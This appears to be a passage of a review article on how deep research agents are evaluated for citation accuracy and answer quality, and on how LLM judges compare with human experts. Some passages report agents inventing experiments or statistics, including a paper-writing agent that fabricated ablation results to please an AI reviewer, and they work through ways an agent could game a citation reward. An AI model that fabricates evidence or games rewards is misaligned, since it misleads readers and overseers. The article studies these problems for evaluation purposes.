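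Both systems answered the same questions in ScholarQA-CS2, so subject matter can't explain the results within that benchmark. GPT-5 still scored higher on both content measures, while Ai2 ScholarQA scored 25 points higher on citation precision and 36 points higher on citation recall. These results are better evidence of a real difference than the reversal between benchmarks.

Some systems may also do well on ScholarQA-CS2 because their developers knew what kind of citation it rewards. Ai2 built both the benchmark and Ai2 ScholarQA, and several of its researchers worked on DR Tulu. But Elicit and SciSpace, which come from other companies, also do well, so familiarity with the benchmark is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

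Shao and colleagues also tested some of the systems on a medical task, with 47 questions about 24 disease-causing gene variants. They measured the share of expert-identified facts that each report contained and the share of its cited claims that the sources fully supported. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro included more of the facts than DR Tulu, but DR Tulu was competitive on support. Content and citation scores therefore differ outside computer science too, although this test is small.

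### Search tools

A system can cite only what its search tools return, and different tools return different kinds of text. DR Tulu has a general web search, a page reader and a paper search that returns relevant paragraphs from full papers. On ScholarQA-CS2, it used the paper search about 90% of the time, so it usually had a passage to cite. A system that gets only web snippets may have to cite a paper without seeing the relevant paragraph.

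In August 2025, Bragg and colleagues reported that, except for the leading tools, the commercial agents they tested didn't beat a simple agent with a good language model and a comprehensive index of papers. Access to the right text can apparently make up for a simpler agent. The commercial agents used their own search tools, so a lower score could reflect what material they could access as well as how well they used it.

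Search results also change over time. When Shao and colleagues repeated 100 Google searches a week later, on average, six of the top ten results were the same. Two systems tested in different weeks may therefore have worked from different evidence, even if they used the same search engine.

A better comparison gives several models the same tools. Shao and colleagues did this on ScholarQA-CS2 with GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B, the much smaller model they used to build DR Tulu.

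| System | Coverage | Relevance | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with its own search | 92.3 | 93.8 | 67.8 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5 with DR Tulu's tools | 74.9 | 93.2 | 42.5 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's tools | 42.8 | 92.1 | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DR Tulu-8B with the same tools | 92.4 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 71.6 |

GPT-5 did worse on all four measures with DR Tulu's tools than with its own. Its coverage fell by 17 points and its precision by 25, so changing the tools and the instructions that came with them affected both content and citations.

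The comparison between GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B is more informative because both used DR Tulu's tools. GPT-5's coverage was 32 points higher, but Qwen3-8B's citation precision was 11 points higher and its citation recall 7 points higher. Tools and subject matter can't explain this result, which is the paper's clearest case of one model answering better and another citing better under similar conditions.

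Even so, Qwen3-8B's claims may have been easier to support. It covered less than half of the rubric, so its answers may have contained fewer and simpler claims. To check this, an evaluator could compare the two models' citations only on claims that both models made. If Qwen3-8B still cited those claims better, the difficulty of the claims wouldn't explain its lead.

The paper also has an error in its DeepResearch Bench results for GPT-5 with DR Tulu's tools. It lists an overall score of 50.3, but the four dimension scores average only 29.6. The dimension scores for GPT-5 with its own search do average 50.3, so the figure may belong to that version.

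### Systems that do well on both

DR Tulu is the main counterexample to a trade-off between citing well and answering well. On ScholarQA-CS2, it has the highest content average of the eight systems and the second-highest citation average. It scores slightly below OpenAI's agent on DeepResearch Bench (45.4 against 46.9) and HealthBench (52.8 against 53.8). Claude 3.7 Sonnet also does well on both measures in Du and colleagues' results, with the second-highest citation accuracy of the 16 systems and the highest RACE score of the 12 search models.

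These systems show that an agent can cite accurately and also answer well, but not whether one capability produces both. Shao and colleagues rewarded both good content and good citations when they trained DR Tulu, so it could have learned two separate skills.

If a single capability produced both good content and good citations, systems with better content should usually have better citations. Across the six strong systems that cite on ScholarQA-CS2, average content and citation scores have a correlation of −0.05. But these systems have very similar content scores, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Adding GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B, both run with DR Tulu's tools, and an earlier version of DR Tulu raises the correlation to about 0.4. Nine systems are too few for a firm estimate, and three of them are versions of the same model.

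A stronger test would give many models of varied ability the same questions, fixed set of documents and citation format. The judge would see the full text of every document, so unreadable pages would no longer be a problem. If the models that answered best still didn't cite best, after allowing for the difficulty of their claims, the case that answering and citing are separate capabilities would be much stronger. If the two rankings largely agreed, much of the present gap would probably come from formats, tools and training choices.

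## Checking the automatic judge against experts

LLM judges produced most of the scores discussed so far, so those scores are only as reliable as the judges. To validate a judge, researchers ask people to assess some of the same material without seeing the judge's verdicts, then count how often the people and the judge agree. They also measure how often people agree with each other, which shows how much disagreement to expect from any judge.

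Many benchmark designers ask experts which of two reports is better overall, then check whether the judge gives that report the higher score. This doesn't show whether the judge's citation scores are accurate. Suppose two reports make ten claims each. Experts who read the sources find full support for eight claims in the first report and five in the second, while the judge accepts ten and nine. The experts and the judge favour the same report, even though the judge has accepted at least six unsupported claims. The experts may also prefer that report for its clarity rather than its citations.

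### Ranking whole reports

In March 2026, Hwang and colleagues tested the ScholarQA-CS2 judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first on whole reports and then on each of its four measures. They hired five annotators, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. In each of 200 comparisons, an annotator read three reports on one question, from a pool of six systems, and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of medals gives three pairwise judgments, or 600 in total. Two annotators did each comparison, which took 45 to 50 minutes.

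The annotators agreed with each other on 55.0% of the pairs. The benchmark's headline score matched their judgments on 51.6% of the pairs, and on 62.4% of those where the annotators agreed. The judge therefore matched the annotators almost as often as they agreed with each other, though that rate was low.

Part of the reason is that a pair counts as a disagreement if only one annotator calls it a tie. According to the paper, half credit for such pairs would raise human agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. This can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it to only 77.5% (55.0 + 45.0/2). Full credit would give 82.9% if exactly one annotator called a tie in 27.9% of the pairs.

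### Ranking systems and ranking single reports

Kendall's tau measures how similarly two rankings order the same items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means exactly reversed rankings, and 0 means that as many pairs disagree as agree. These are the ranks that the annotators and the judge gave the six systems:

| System | Annotators | Judge |
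|---|---|---|
| Ai2's ScholarQA | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller model trained on ScholarQA's answers | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

The six systems form 15 pairs. The judge ranks 11 of them in the same order as the annotators and four in the opposite order, so Kendall's τ is (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47. Three of the four reversed pairs include Elicit. Without Elicit, the other five systems form 10 pairs, only one of them reversed, and τ would be (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80.

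Hwang and colleagues report slightly lower figures, 0.40 with Elicit and 0.70 without it, possibly because they averaged two sets of questions. They used a variant called tau-b, which allows for ties:

τ-b = (S − O) ÷ √((S + O + T₁) × (S + O + T₂)),

where S and O are the numbers of pairs in the same and opposite order, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in only one of the two rankings.

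For single reports, tau-b was only 0.25. Without ties, that would mean the judge ordered 62.5% of pairs as the annotators did and reversed the rest. The judge agrees more with the annotators when ranking systems because each system's score averages many reports, so random errors partly cancel. Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same system, as the results for Elicit suggest. The researchers suspect that putting all the reports in a common format made Elicit's harder to appreciate.

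Du and colleagues found a similar gap for RACE, the content score of DeepResearch Bench. Across four agents, average RACE scores and average expert scores had a correlation of 0.995. Within single tasks, the correlation averaged 0.60, even after the researchers dropped 13 of the 50 tasks because the experts' scores were inconsistent. A near-perfect correlation across four agents is therefore weak evidence that a judge is reliable. A plain prompt that asked the judge for a score also reached 0.989, yet it picked the experts' preferred report in only 58.9% of pairs, compared with 71.3% for RACE.

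### Judging one measure at a time

Hwang and colleagues then asked annotators to assess each measure directly. Before ranking the reports, the annotators marked irrelevant passages in each one, rated its coverage on a five-point scale, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims.

The researchers compared the judge with human annotators in two settings. In the near-expert setting, four annotators chose questions close to their field, giving 60 pairs of reports. In the deep-expert setting, all five wrote questions about research they knew intimately, giving 75 pairs. The table shows how often the judge's scores favored the same report as the annotators' overall preference, and how often they favored the same report as the annotators' own ratings on the same measure.

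| Judge's score | Preference, original 600 pairs | Preference, near-expert | Preference, deep-expert | Same measure, near-expert | Same measure, deep-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | 51.6% | 65.0% | 57.3% | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Coverage | 47.3% | 25.0% | 25.3% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 34.5% | 31.7% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 42.3% | 53.3% | 49.3% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
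| Citation recall | 41.9% | 43.3% | 49.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% |

The judge's coverage score agreed with the annotators' coverage ratings more than twice as often as with their overall preferences. A low match with overall preferences therefore doesn't show that a judge measures coverage badly, since people may prefer reports for reasons other than coverage.

In both expert settings, overall preference followed the two citation measures more closely than coverage or relevance. Evaluators often use human preference to measure answer quality, but these experts' preferences seem to have depended partly on citations, which makes answer quality harder to separate from citation quality. If so, citation quality would affect both scores in a comparison between preference and citation scores.

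The order of the tasks may explain some of this result. The annotators ranked the reports right after checking the citations, so they were probably still thinking about citations. In the original 600 pairs, where they only ranked the reports, preference matched coverage slightly better than it matched either citation measure. Coverage scores are also similar among strong systems, which makes them less able to predict a preference.

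The annotators also weighted the measures differently, so a fixed average of the four can't match every annotator's preferences. One annotator's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed citation recall and relevance.

The samples are small. With 60 pairs, a figure of 65% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and the true margin is wider because each set of three reports supplies three of the pairs. The drop from 65.0% for near-experts to 57.3% for deep experts could easily be chance, so it only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that the judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. The gap between citation precision and coverage is more convincing. In the near-expert setting, precision matched preference in 32 pairs and coverage matched it in 15, and the deep-expert setting shows a similar gap.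 Five people are enough to show that experts differ, but too few to show how most experts weigh citations against content.

Human annotators can also change their assessments on review. The researchers showed the annotators 151 passages from 20 reports with many disagreements about relevance, along with the judge's reasons where available. The annotators kept their own verdict in only 15% to 17% of cases. In the rest, they either adopted the judge's verdict or called the difference subjective. Near-experts adopted the judge's verdict more often than deep experts did, perhaps because they were less sure of their own.

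### Checking the same claims

In the expert settings, the annotators chose which claims to check, so they and the judge often assessed different ones. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which 15 researchers used the excerpts supplied with the citations to assess 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. The researchers could mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources supported every part of it.

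The researchers agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, which determines citation recall, and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim, which determines citation precision. Without Elicit's reports, whose claims confused many of the researchers, agreement rose to 75% for recall and 81% for precision.

The judge and the researchers disagreed about full support on about 25 of 80 claims. The judge was more lenient in 85% of these disagreements, or about 21 claims, and stricter on about four. It therefore found full support for roughly 17 more claims than the researchers did, a difference of 21 percentage points. A system with a reported citation recall of 70 might score closer to 50 with human assessors, though 80 claims are too few to correct scores precisely.

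The citation judge for DeepResearch Bench did much better in the 100-pair test mentioned earlier, where Du and colleagues found it agreed with 96% of people's "support" verdicts and 92% of their "not support" verdicts. Deciding whether a whole page gives enough evidence may be easier than checking every part of a claim against short excerpts. The 92% is also based on few cases. If people judged a quarter of the pairs unsupported, the judge would have agreed with them on 23 out of 25.

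### Support assessments at TREC

The TREC tests provide far more data, although their systems wrote short answers from a fixed collection. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's trained assessors on answers from 45 submissions. The assessors made 6,742 judgments on 22 topics without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and 4,165 on 14 other topics with those labels visible. Each judgment covered one sentence and the first passage it cited.

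Without the labels in view, the assessors chose the same one of three levels as GPT-4o in 56% of cases. If both had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would have matched about 34% of the time. These are the proportions:

| Verdict | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |
| Average, with half credit for partial support | 53.1% | 64.1% |

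GPT-4o's average was 11 points higher than the assessors', mainly because it often marked partial support where they marked none. But it ranked the submissions much as they did, with a tau above 0.79, so a lenient judge can still give a useful ranking.

When the assessors could see GPT-4o's labels, agreement rose to 72%. The topics were different, but some assessors probably deferred to the labels, so the higher figure is poor evidence that the judge is accurate.

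An automatic judge can be more lenient than people and still be right. Thakur and colleagues asked another person to reassess 537 cases where GPT-4o and the original assessor disagreed. This person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% to 52% of cases and with the original assessor in 31% to 37%. Some assessors had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as missing the end of a sentence or rating a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme. The reassessment relied on one person and left out cases where the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, so it couldn't detect mistakes they shared.

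A second model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o much more closely than the person did. Hwang and colleagues also found correlations of 0.73 to 0.92 between the headline scores from six judges. Agreement between models shows that a score doesn't depend much on the choice of judge, but the models may make the same errors.

The gap between human assessors and an automatic judge was wider in another TREC test a year later. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) evaluated short English reports written from news in up to four languages. Assessors and an automatic evaluator based on Llama 3 each measured the share of fully supported sentences in every submission. The tau between their rankings of the submissions was 0.663, but the correlation for single topics was only 0.440. In the submission that the assessors scored highest, they judged 64% of sentences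 to be supported, while the evaluator's figure was 93%.

Of the 25,032 labels behind the human figures, 7,961 came from GPT-5 Mini, which the organizers used to fill in labels left missing by an error in distributing the work. They suspect that the model was strict, but on 1,000 pairs with human labels it accepted about as many as the assessors had, so using it probably explains little of the gap.

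Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. The evaluator's scores, many above 90%, fit this conclusion better than the assessors' scores, which never exceeded 65%.

### Comparing agreement across benchmarks

Differences in published agreement figures between benchmarks can reflect how the researchers ran each test as well as how good the judge is. The figures for *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) are based on 31 annotators, nearly all doctoral students, across eight fields.

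| | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems compared | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| People agree with each other | 55.0% | 68.4% | 84% |
| Judge agrees with people | 51.6% | 71.3% | 74% |
| Human verdict | Medals, with ties allowed | Average score from three experts | Most votes, clear preferences only |

All three comparisons concern overall preference, so none of them validates a citation score.

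Hwang and colleagues show how much the choice of systems matters by recalculating agreement for subsets of their six systems:

| Systems compared | Annotators with each other | Judge with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three of clearly different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Best and worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The judge and the annotators are the same in every row, yet their agreement ranges from 43% to 84%. People and judges can easily tell a strong report from a weak one, but may split almost evenly on two similar reports. A larger set of systems usually contains more pairs of similar quality, which lowers average agreement. The first row, where the judge did worst, is therefore the most relevant to an evaluator choosing between two leading agents.

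Agreement figures also depend on how ties are handled and how expert scores are combined. ResearchQA leaves out pairs without a clear human preference and gives the judge half credit when it calls a tie, both of which make agreement easier. DeepResearch Bench compares the judge with the average of three experts' scores, which contains less random error than one expert's score and is therefore easier to match. The judge agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other, but this doesn't show that it is better than an expert.

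Averages can also hide leniency in content scores. On a scale from 0 to 4, ResearchQA's judge and its annotators differed by only 0.11 on average when rating how well answers covered the rubric points. But the judge rated 26.0% of points as completely covered, compared with 12.3% for the annotators. If a benchmark counted only complete coverage, the judge's score would therefore be about twice the annotators'.

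An automatic judge that closely follows the human procedure can still rank submissions well. In another TREC track, where systems helped readers assess whether news was trustworthy, the judge used the same rubrics as the assessors. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports a tau of 0.872 between the judge's ranking and the assessors' ranking for written reports, based on the reports' content and not their citations.

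### Judges reading long reports

Most tests of LLM judges use answers of a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while deep research reports often run to thousands. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which compares judges with experts on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews and creative writing.

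The comparison covered eight judges, each tested alone, with a rubric, with a reference answer, and with both. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference answer, matched the experts 67.4% of the time, and the average over all 32 combinations was 56.4%. For most of the tasks, guessing between two outputs would match the experts about 50% of the time.

A rubric made automatic judging of research reports more accurate. On reports from DeepResearch Bench, average accuracy rose from 54.8% to 70.8%, close to the 71.3% that Du and colleagues found with their own judge. On a new set of reports that kept their original tables, figures and layout, it rose only from 41.8% to 47.9%. Longer outputs lowered accuracy on some tasks but not others, so length alone doesn't explain the errors.

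A long report can mislead a judge. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field in a chemistry program when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens but addressed the uncertain orientation in only a few sentences. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, apparently rewarding the amount of related material, while the human score was 5.87.

Some judges also favoured an output because of its position. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two medical reviews, GPT-5.2's second verdict contradicted its first in 55.6% of pairs. LongJudgeBench doesn't test citation support, where a judge can compare one claim with one passage at a time, so its results don't show that citation judges are equally unreliable.

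### A procedure for validating a citation judge

To check a citation judge, an evaluator could start by having experts label about 300 claims. If the judge and the experts agree on around 75% of them, the margin of error is about 5 points, compared with 9 or 10 for 80 claims. Claims in one report often share the same faults, so three claims from each of 100 reports are more informative than 30 from each of ten. To find out whether the judge favours a particular system, the evaluator needs about 100 claims from each system.

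The evaluator should draw claims at random from the judge's own list and give experts the same text that the judge saw. If the experts choose the claims, disagreements about whether a source supports a claim get mixed up with differences in which claims were chosen. Because this sample misses some errors, the experts should also search some reports for claims that the judge failed to list, and open the full source for some citations to check that the excerpt is genuine and in context.

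Two people should assess each claim independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third should settle disagreements. All three need to know the field well enough to understand the sources. Raters of coverage and relevance should resemble the report's intended readers, since specialists may expect more than a general reader does.

The results should include every combination of verdicts, not just the rate of agreement. Here is an invented example for one system:

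| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find full support | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| People don't find full support | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Total | 198 | 102 | 300 |

Agreement is (162 + 84)/300, or 82%. The judge accepts 90% of the supported claims (162/180) but also 30% of the unsupported ones (36/120), so it reports a citation recall of 0.66 instead of 0.60. With these error rates, an evaluator can correct a score from a larger set of reports:

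corrected recall = (judge's recall − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30)

If the judge gives a second system 0.54, its corrected recall is 0.40. The gap between the two systems is 12 points before correction and 20 points after, because a lenient judge raises the weaker system's score more. The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, so the evaluator should publish those rates for each system, along with human agreement, margins of error and the treatment of ties. The evaluator should also repeat the test whenever the judge model or its prompt changes.

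## What happens when an agent is trained or repaired for citations

Comparing different agents can't show whether citing and answering are separate abilities, because the agents differ in too many other ways. Changing a single agent is a cleaner test. If the abilities are separate, a developer should be able to improve the agent's citations while its answers stay nearly the same, or the reverse. If both scores change, the result is harder to interpret, because the training or repair may have affected two abilities at once.

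### How DR Tulu's citation reward works

Shao and colleagues first trained DR Tulu on about 16,000 examples of research, most of them generated by GPT-5, and then used reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the agent writes eight reports for each question, an LLM judge scores them, and training makes the agent more likely to produce reports like the higher-scoring ones. The score combines a rubric for the content with separate rewards for citations, searching and format.

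The citation reward is

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited sources that resolve.

A source resolves if its identifier matches a snippet the agent retrieved. Each claim's score is the F1 of its support (1, 0.5 or 0) and its relevance (1 or 0), combined the same way as precision and recall in SciConBench. To score both, the judge reads all the snippets cited for the claim together. A claim without a citation scores 0 if the judge decides it needs one, and 1 otherwise.

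The school passage would score as follows:

| Claim | Support | Relevance | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: students slept longer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: fewer late arrivals | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: exam marks rise | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| D: one district in six | 0, needs a citation | 1 | 0 |
| E: fewer car crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average claim score is 0.53. Four of the five sources resolve, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 0.80, or 0.64. Narrowing claim C to what Cole found would raise the reward by only 0.04, so the agent has little incentive to correct an overstatement.

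### What training changed

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision on ScholarQA-CS2 by 25.2 points and its citation recall by 20.0. It also raised coverage by 11.0 points and relevance by 7.8. Because the training rewarded both content and citations, these gains don't show whether one improvement caused the other.

The intermediate versions of DR Tulu are more informative. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports scores after 1,000 and 1,900 training steps, and the table combines these with the figures from Shao and colleagues' own paper.

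| Stage | Coverage | Relevance | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with search | 42.8 | 92.1 | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| After training on examples | 81.4 | 91.0 | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,000 | 84.8 | 95.4 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| Step 1,900 | 89.6 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Step 4,000 (final) | 92.4 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 71.6 |

Coverage and the citation scores improved at different times. Training on examples nearly doubled coverage but added only about 11 points to each citation measure. The first 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning then added about 25 points to each citation measure and only 3.4 to coverage. Over the remaining 3,000 steps, coverage rose by another 7.6 points, while citation precision stayed level and citation recall fell by 4.5 points.

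This is better evidence for separate abilities than the totals, but it has limits. Precision had little room to rise because it was already above 90 at step 1,000. Recall had more room, but a report that covers more points also makes more claims that need sources, so recall could fall even if the agent cited as carefully as before. The smaller changes may also be noise, since Shao and colleagues give the agent a headline score of 85.8 at step 1,000, while Zhu and colleagues give 86.7.

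An experiment with simpler rubrics suggests the same thing. Shao and colleagues trained an early version of the agent for 500 steps with three kinds of fixed rubric. Its ScholarQA-CS2 score rose by 7 to 10 points, but its average on the other three benchmarks, which score only content, fell by 0.5 to 2.3 points. Better citations would explain this pattern, since citation quality makes up half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score. But all the training questions came from a scientific collection, so the agent may also have become better at answering scientific questions and worse at others.

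### Switching the citation reward off

Shao and colleagues tested how much the citation reward contributed by splitting the training into two runs at step 650, one with the reward and one without, and continuing both to step 1,300. The average score over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. The researchers conclude that the rubrics drove most of the agent's gains.

The result is weaker evidence about citations than it seems, because only ScholarQA-CS2 scores them. Its two citation measures make up one eighth of the four-benchmark average. If both had fallen by 10 points and nothing else had changed, the average would have fallen by only 1.25 points.

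The headline score on ScholarQA-CS2 was also nearly the same with the reward (86.4) as without it (86.7), but citations may still have changed. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900 of the main run, DR Tulu's headline score barely moved, even though coverage rose by 4.8 points and both citation measures fell by at least 2 points.

Both runs had also used the citation reward for their first 650 steps. The experiment therefore shows that an agent that has already learned to cite can train for a while without the reward and keep its overall scores, but not that rubrics alone would have taught it to cite.

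The main run suggests that citation performance declines without further reward. Shao and colleagues turned the citation reward off after step 650 because it had stopped helping and slowed training considerably. They turned it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. The content rewards had stayed on throughout, but apparently they were not enough to maintain the citations.

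A clearer test would start four runs from the same checkpoint: one with only the rubric reward, one with only the citation reward, one with both and one with neither. It would report content and citation scores separately for each run. Shao and colleagues say that testing every combination of rewards was beyond their budget; the final run alone took 70 days.

### When the content reward also checks facts

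The rubric reward may itself train an agent to use sources faithfully, which would help explain why removing the citation reward made little difference. In DR Tulu's training, a model writes the rubrics after reading search results. More than half of the rubric points require a specific fact, compared with 22% when the model writes them from memory. An agent can satisfy such a point by reporting its sources accurately, even if it doesn't cite them.

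Zhu and colleagues tie the rubric to evidence more closely. Their method, DeepRubric, starts with a topic, divides it into smaller and smaller questions, and retrieves documents for each. A model then writes the research question and its rubric from the same material. For a factual point, the judge receives the supporting evidence along with the point.

To test the rubrics, the researchers took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors, such as a wrong date. The original scored higher than the altered version in 93.9% of pairs with these rubrics, and in 86.8% with rubrics written from the question and search results. This content score therefore partly measures accuracy, so an improvement in it can't be attributed to a change in answering alone.

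Their agent, built on the same small model as DR Tulu, improved in both coverage and citation accuracy during reinforcement learning. Coverage rose from 78.4 to 86.4, citation precision from 83.9 to 91.5 and citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2. Before reinforcement learning, its coverage was slightly lower than DR Tulu's at the same stage, but its citation precision was almost 19 points higher. The two agents had learned from different sets of examples, which evidently led to similar coverage but very different citation accuracy.

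### Replacing only the report writer

Retraining can alter everything an agent does, so replacing one component changes the agent more precisely. In August 2026, Wu tested ClaimWriter, a new report writer, alongside an audit called ClaimProbe. Replacing only the writer cut hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 and left overall quality largely unchanged. For example, a hallucination rate of 18% of a report's claims would fall to between 4% and 7%.

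Much of the hallucination must therefore have depended on how the agent wrote the report, and it could be reduced without better searching. That quality stayed stable is evidence that faithfulness can change separately from quality, but the strength of this evidence depends on how quality was scored. A judge that doesn't check facts may give a report the same score before and after its false statements are removed.

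### Tracing an error to one component

Hirsch and colleagues developed a way to find the component that needs repair. Their method starts with a badly cited sentence in the final report and tests it against the material that the component which wrote it had received:

1. An LLM judge collects every passage in that material that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
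2. The judge sets aside passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the component relied on uncited material.
3. The judge compares the sentence's citations with those of the passages. The sentence may have no citations, or too few to cover what it states.

If the sentence passes, the method moves back to the component that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the test. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original document.

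Suppose the final report and the researcher's notes both contain the claim that later school starts raise exam marks, and the notes cite Cole for it. The orchestrator passes because it copied the notes correctly. But the passage the researcher received was about mathematics marks at one school, which doesn't fully support the claim, so the researcher made the error.

Such a test works only if the claims keep their qualifiers. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which looks for hallucinations throughout the research process, has a model review the extracted claims a second time. The model may separate independent facts but must keep conditions and qualifiers, such as "at one school", attached to the facts they limit.

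Here are the results for AI-Q, the Nvidia system. The second column gives the share of each component's sampled output that contained an error, and the third shows where the errors in the final reports began.

| Component | Output with an error | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied snippets | 3.8% | None |
| Searcher, summaries of several documents | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
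| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The researcher made errors far more often than the orchestrator, yet the method traced few of the final errors to it, partly because some of the researcher's notes never reach the report. The method also works backwards and stops at the first error, so it tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator. If the researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

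The tracing also depends on an LLM judge. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the judge's label (a type of error or no error) matched the human label 76% of the time.

### Two small repairs to AI-Q

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two repairs separately. One replaced the researcher's notes with snippets from the pages the notes cited, since the snippets were much more reliable. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

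The table gives the results on the 50 English questions of DeepResearch Bench, with standard errors.

| Version | RACE | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 52.6 ± 0.4 | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 52.4 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 |
| Added instruction | 52.6 ± 0.6 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 |

Both repairs raised recall by about 5 points and precision by 3 to 7, while RACE, the content score, hardly changed. One would expect this if citing and answering were distinct.

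Hirsch and colleagues call the improvement in citations substantial, but it is less certain than the finding that RACE stayed stable. If we treat the versions' scores as independent, the gain in recall is only about as large as its standard error. All three versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question could give a more precise estimate. The gain in precision from using snippets is somewhat more certain, at nearly twice its standard error.

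RACE is also not very sensitive to this kind of repair, because its judge receives neither the citations nor the sources. Adding a missing citation can't raise the score directly, and removing an invented statistic may not either. The orchestrator in TrajectoryKit, another of the systems tested, often cited sources for precise statistics it had invented. TrajectoryKit's citation recall was only 7.1%, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent, but the two had similar RACE scores.

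The RACE score stayed stable, so the orchestrator probably did not follow the new instruction by leaving out much of the report's content. Doing so would likely have lowered the comprehensiveness score, and RACE with it.

### Feedback that encourages invention

Revising a text to raise its quality score can also make it less faithful. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that writes research papers and revises them after comments from an AI reviewer. When the reviewer asked for more ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes), the writing agent often invented the studies and their results, and the review score went up.

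The developers told the paper-writing agent not to invent data, but it still tended to do so unless it also received enough real experimental results. A single instruction seemed to help AI-Q, whose orchestrator usually had a supporting source but had failed to cite it properly. The paper-writing agent had no experiment to report, and an instruction can't supply missing evidence.

### Raising citation scores without better research

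An agent in training may find ways to earn a citation reward without helping the reader. The table shows DR Tulu's reward for several versions of the school passage.

| Change to the passage | Average claim score | Sources that resolve | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 4/5 | 0.64 |
| Replace claim C with a sentence copied from Cole | 0.60 | 4/5 | 0.68 |
| Delete claims C, D and E | 1.00 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
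| Repeat claim A five times in different words | 0.77 | 4/5 | 0.78 |
| Delete only the Brook citation | 0.53 | 3/4 | 0.62 |

Bing Chat's answers in 2023 showed that copied sentences can be well supported and still not answer the question. The judge's instructions can also reward copying. Zhu and colleagues' prompt gives full support only to statements almost identical to the source, so a good paraphrase may score lower than a copy. An evaluator can detect copying by measuring how closely the report's wording matches the cited passages, as Liu and colleagues did with BLEU. High overlap is harmless in a quotation or a technical definition, so the evaluator should also check whether the copied sentences help answer the question.

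DR Tulu's training addresses copying with negative rubrics. At each step, a model compares the agent's reports on a question and writes new rubric points, including penalties for faults in the reports. Shao and colleagues give verbatim copying as an example of a fault these penalties can suppress, but they demonstrated the effect on a different one. When they trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, some of its answers contained irrelevant Python code, and negative rubrics made this less common.

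The method can stop penalizing a fault that all the reports share. To keep the rubric short, the training drops any new point on which all the reports for a question score the same. If all eight reports copied their sources to the same extent, the penalty for copying would disappear, whereas a fixed limit on word overlap would still detect the copying.

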